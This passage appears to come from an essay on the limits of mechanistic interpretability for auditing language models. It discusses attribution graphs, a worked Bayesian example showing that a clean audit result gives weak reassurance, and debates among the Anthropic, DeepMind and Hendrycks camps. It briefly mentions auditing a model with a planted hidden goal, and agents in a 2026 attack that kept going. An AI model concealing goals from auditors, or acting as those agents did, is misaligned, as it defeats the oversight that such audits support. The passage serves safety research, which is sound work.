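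These correlations are valuable because they don't depend on pushing the model into an unnatural state. An intervention alone could have misled the researchers. Switching off another group eliminated harmful replies entirely, but that group appeared to handle following instructions in general, so the result does little to explain why this prompt was dangerous.

People do want this output explained, but it still met several of the conditions behind the earlier successes. The prompt was short, much depended on how the reply began, and the researchers had 150 natural comparisons with known results. Automation made the study more practical, since sorting the neurons by hand on all 150 would have been slow. For an agent's transcript with millions of tokens, investigators have no such set of comparisons unless they can rerun the agent many times from the same point.

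Arora and colleagues also mention that researchers could avoid graphs altogether by training a language model to translate another model's internal states into words. Researchers could in principle use this method on any output. But the resulting descriptions might be wrong in the same way as a model's account of its own arithmetic, so researchers would still have to test them by intervening.

### Whether better tools will close the gap

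Lindsey and colleagues write that their present method is far from adequate for guaranteeing that a powerful model is safe, but that working on its known limitations can close the gap. They have good reasons for optimism, because they can explain most of their failures and later work has already partly addressed one of the main causes, frozen attention patterns. Their view also doesn't depend on cross-layer transcoders, which they expect to replace.

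Some obstacles, such as a decision spread over a thousand tokens, aren't caused by the tool. The known limitations come from the prompts that were tried, and explanations of other kinds of output may fail for reasons nobody has encountered yet.

An auditor has a further problem, because a tool that often fails gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a hidden problem, and $d$ the probability that the tool would find it. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

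$$P = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 25%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem only to 7.7%. With $d$ at 90%, it falls to 1.1%. The 25% is only an illustration, since the one-in-four figure for satisfying insight isn't a detection rate. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that finding no problem with their method would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

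In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Detecting problems is easier than explaining every output. For example, in the model with the hidden goal, the relevant features were active in every conversation, so an auditor could have found them by tracing almost any of its outputs.

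That model is also the weak point in the comparison, because researchers had planted the goal and knew which documents described it. The word "reliably" refers to problems that nobody planted, so testing the claim would require a detection rate for those problems. The estimate of a quarter comes from one team studying one model, so there is no trend to extrapolate to 2027.

### Whether to aim for full explanations

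Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a different lesson from similar evidence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge progress by tasks with measurable results.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack supports this approach. Investigators explained within days why the agents had kept going, using imperfect transcripts and messages and without needing a circuit. Nanda's experience also supports it, since his team had mostly failed to reverse-engineer how a model recalls which sports athletes play.

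Lindsey and colleagues reasonably reply that simple methods are good at testing an existing hypothesis, but that finding the right one is often the hardest part. They expect this to get harder as models improve. Many of their findings surprised them, though this evidence is weaker because they didn't record their guesses in advance. The banana question is still a fair example, because the trace led them away from their first guess.

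In practice the two approaches overlap. Nanda is also an author of the paper on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* tools (2025), and their public demo covers safety-relevant features and circuits in the largest Gemma 3 model.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to brains, the weather and other complex systems whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts. They argue that we should not expect an account of such a system to be both short enough to understand and faithful to the details. They recommend starting from patterns across the whole system and working down only as far as necessary.

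Lindsey and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. They say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and that apparently only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. If a full explanation must be intelligible and leave nothing out, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that most outputs will never have one.

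Their objection is much weaker against partial explanations of single outputs. A meteorologist can explain why it rained on a particular afternoon without being able to track every parcel of air. Likewise, the swap from Texas to California explains why Haiku wrote "Austin" and not "Sacramento" without requiring anyone to understand the rest of the model first.

The line-breaking case partly supports both sides. The curve for the character count is the kind of higher-level description that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but Gurnee and colleagues found it only after tracing the individual features.
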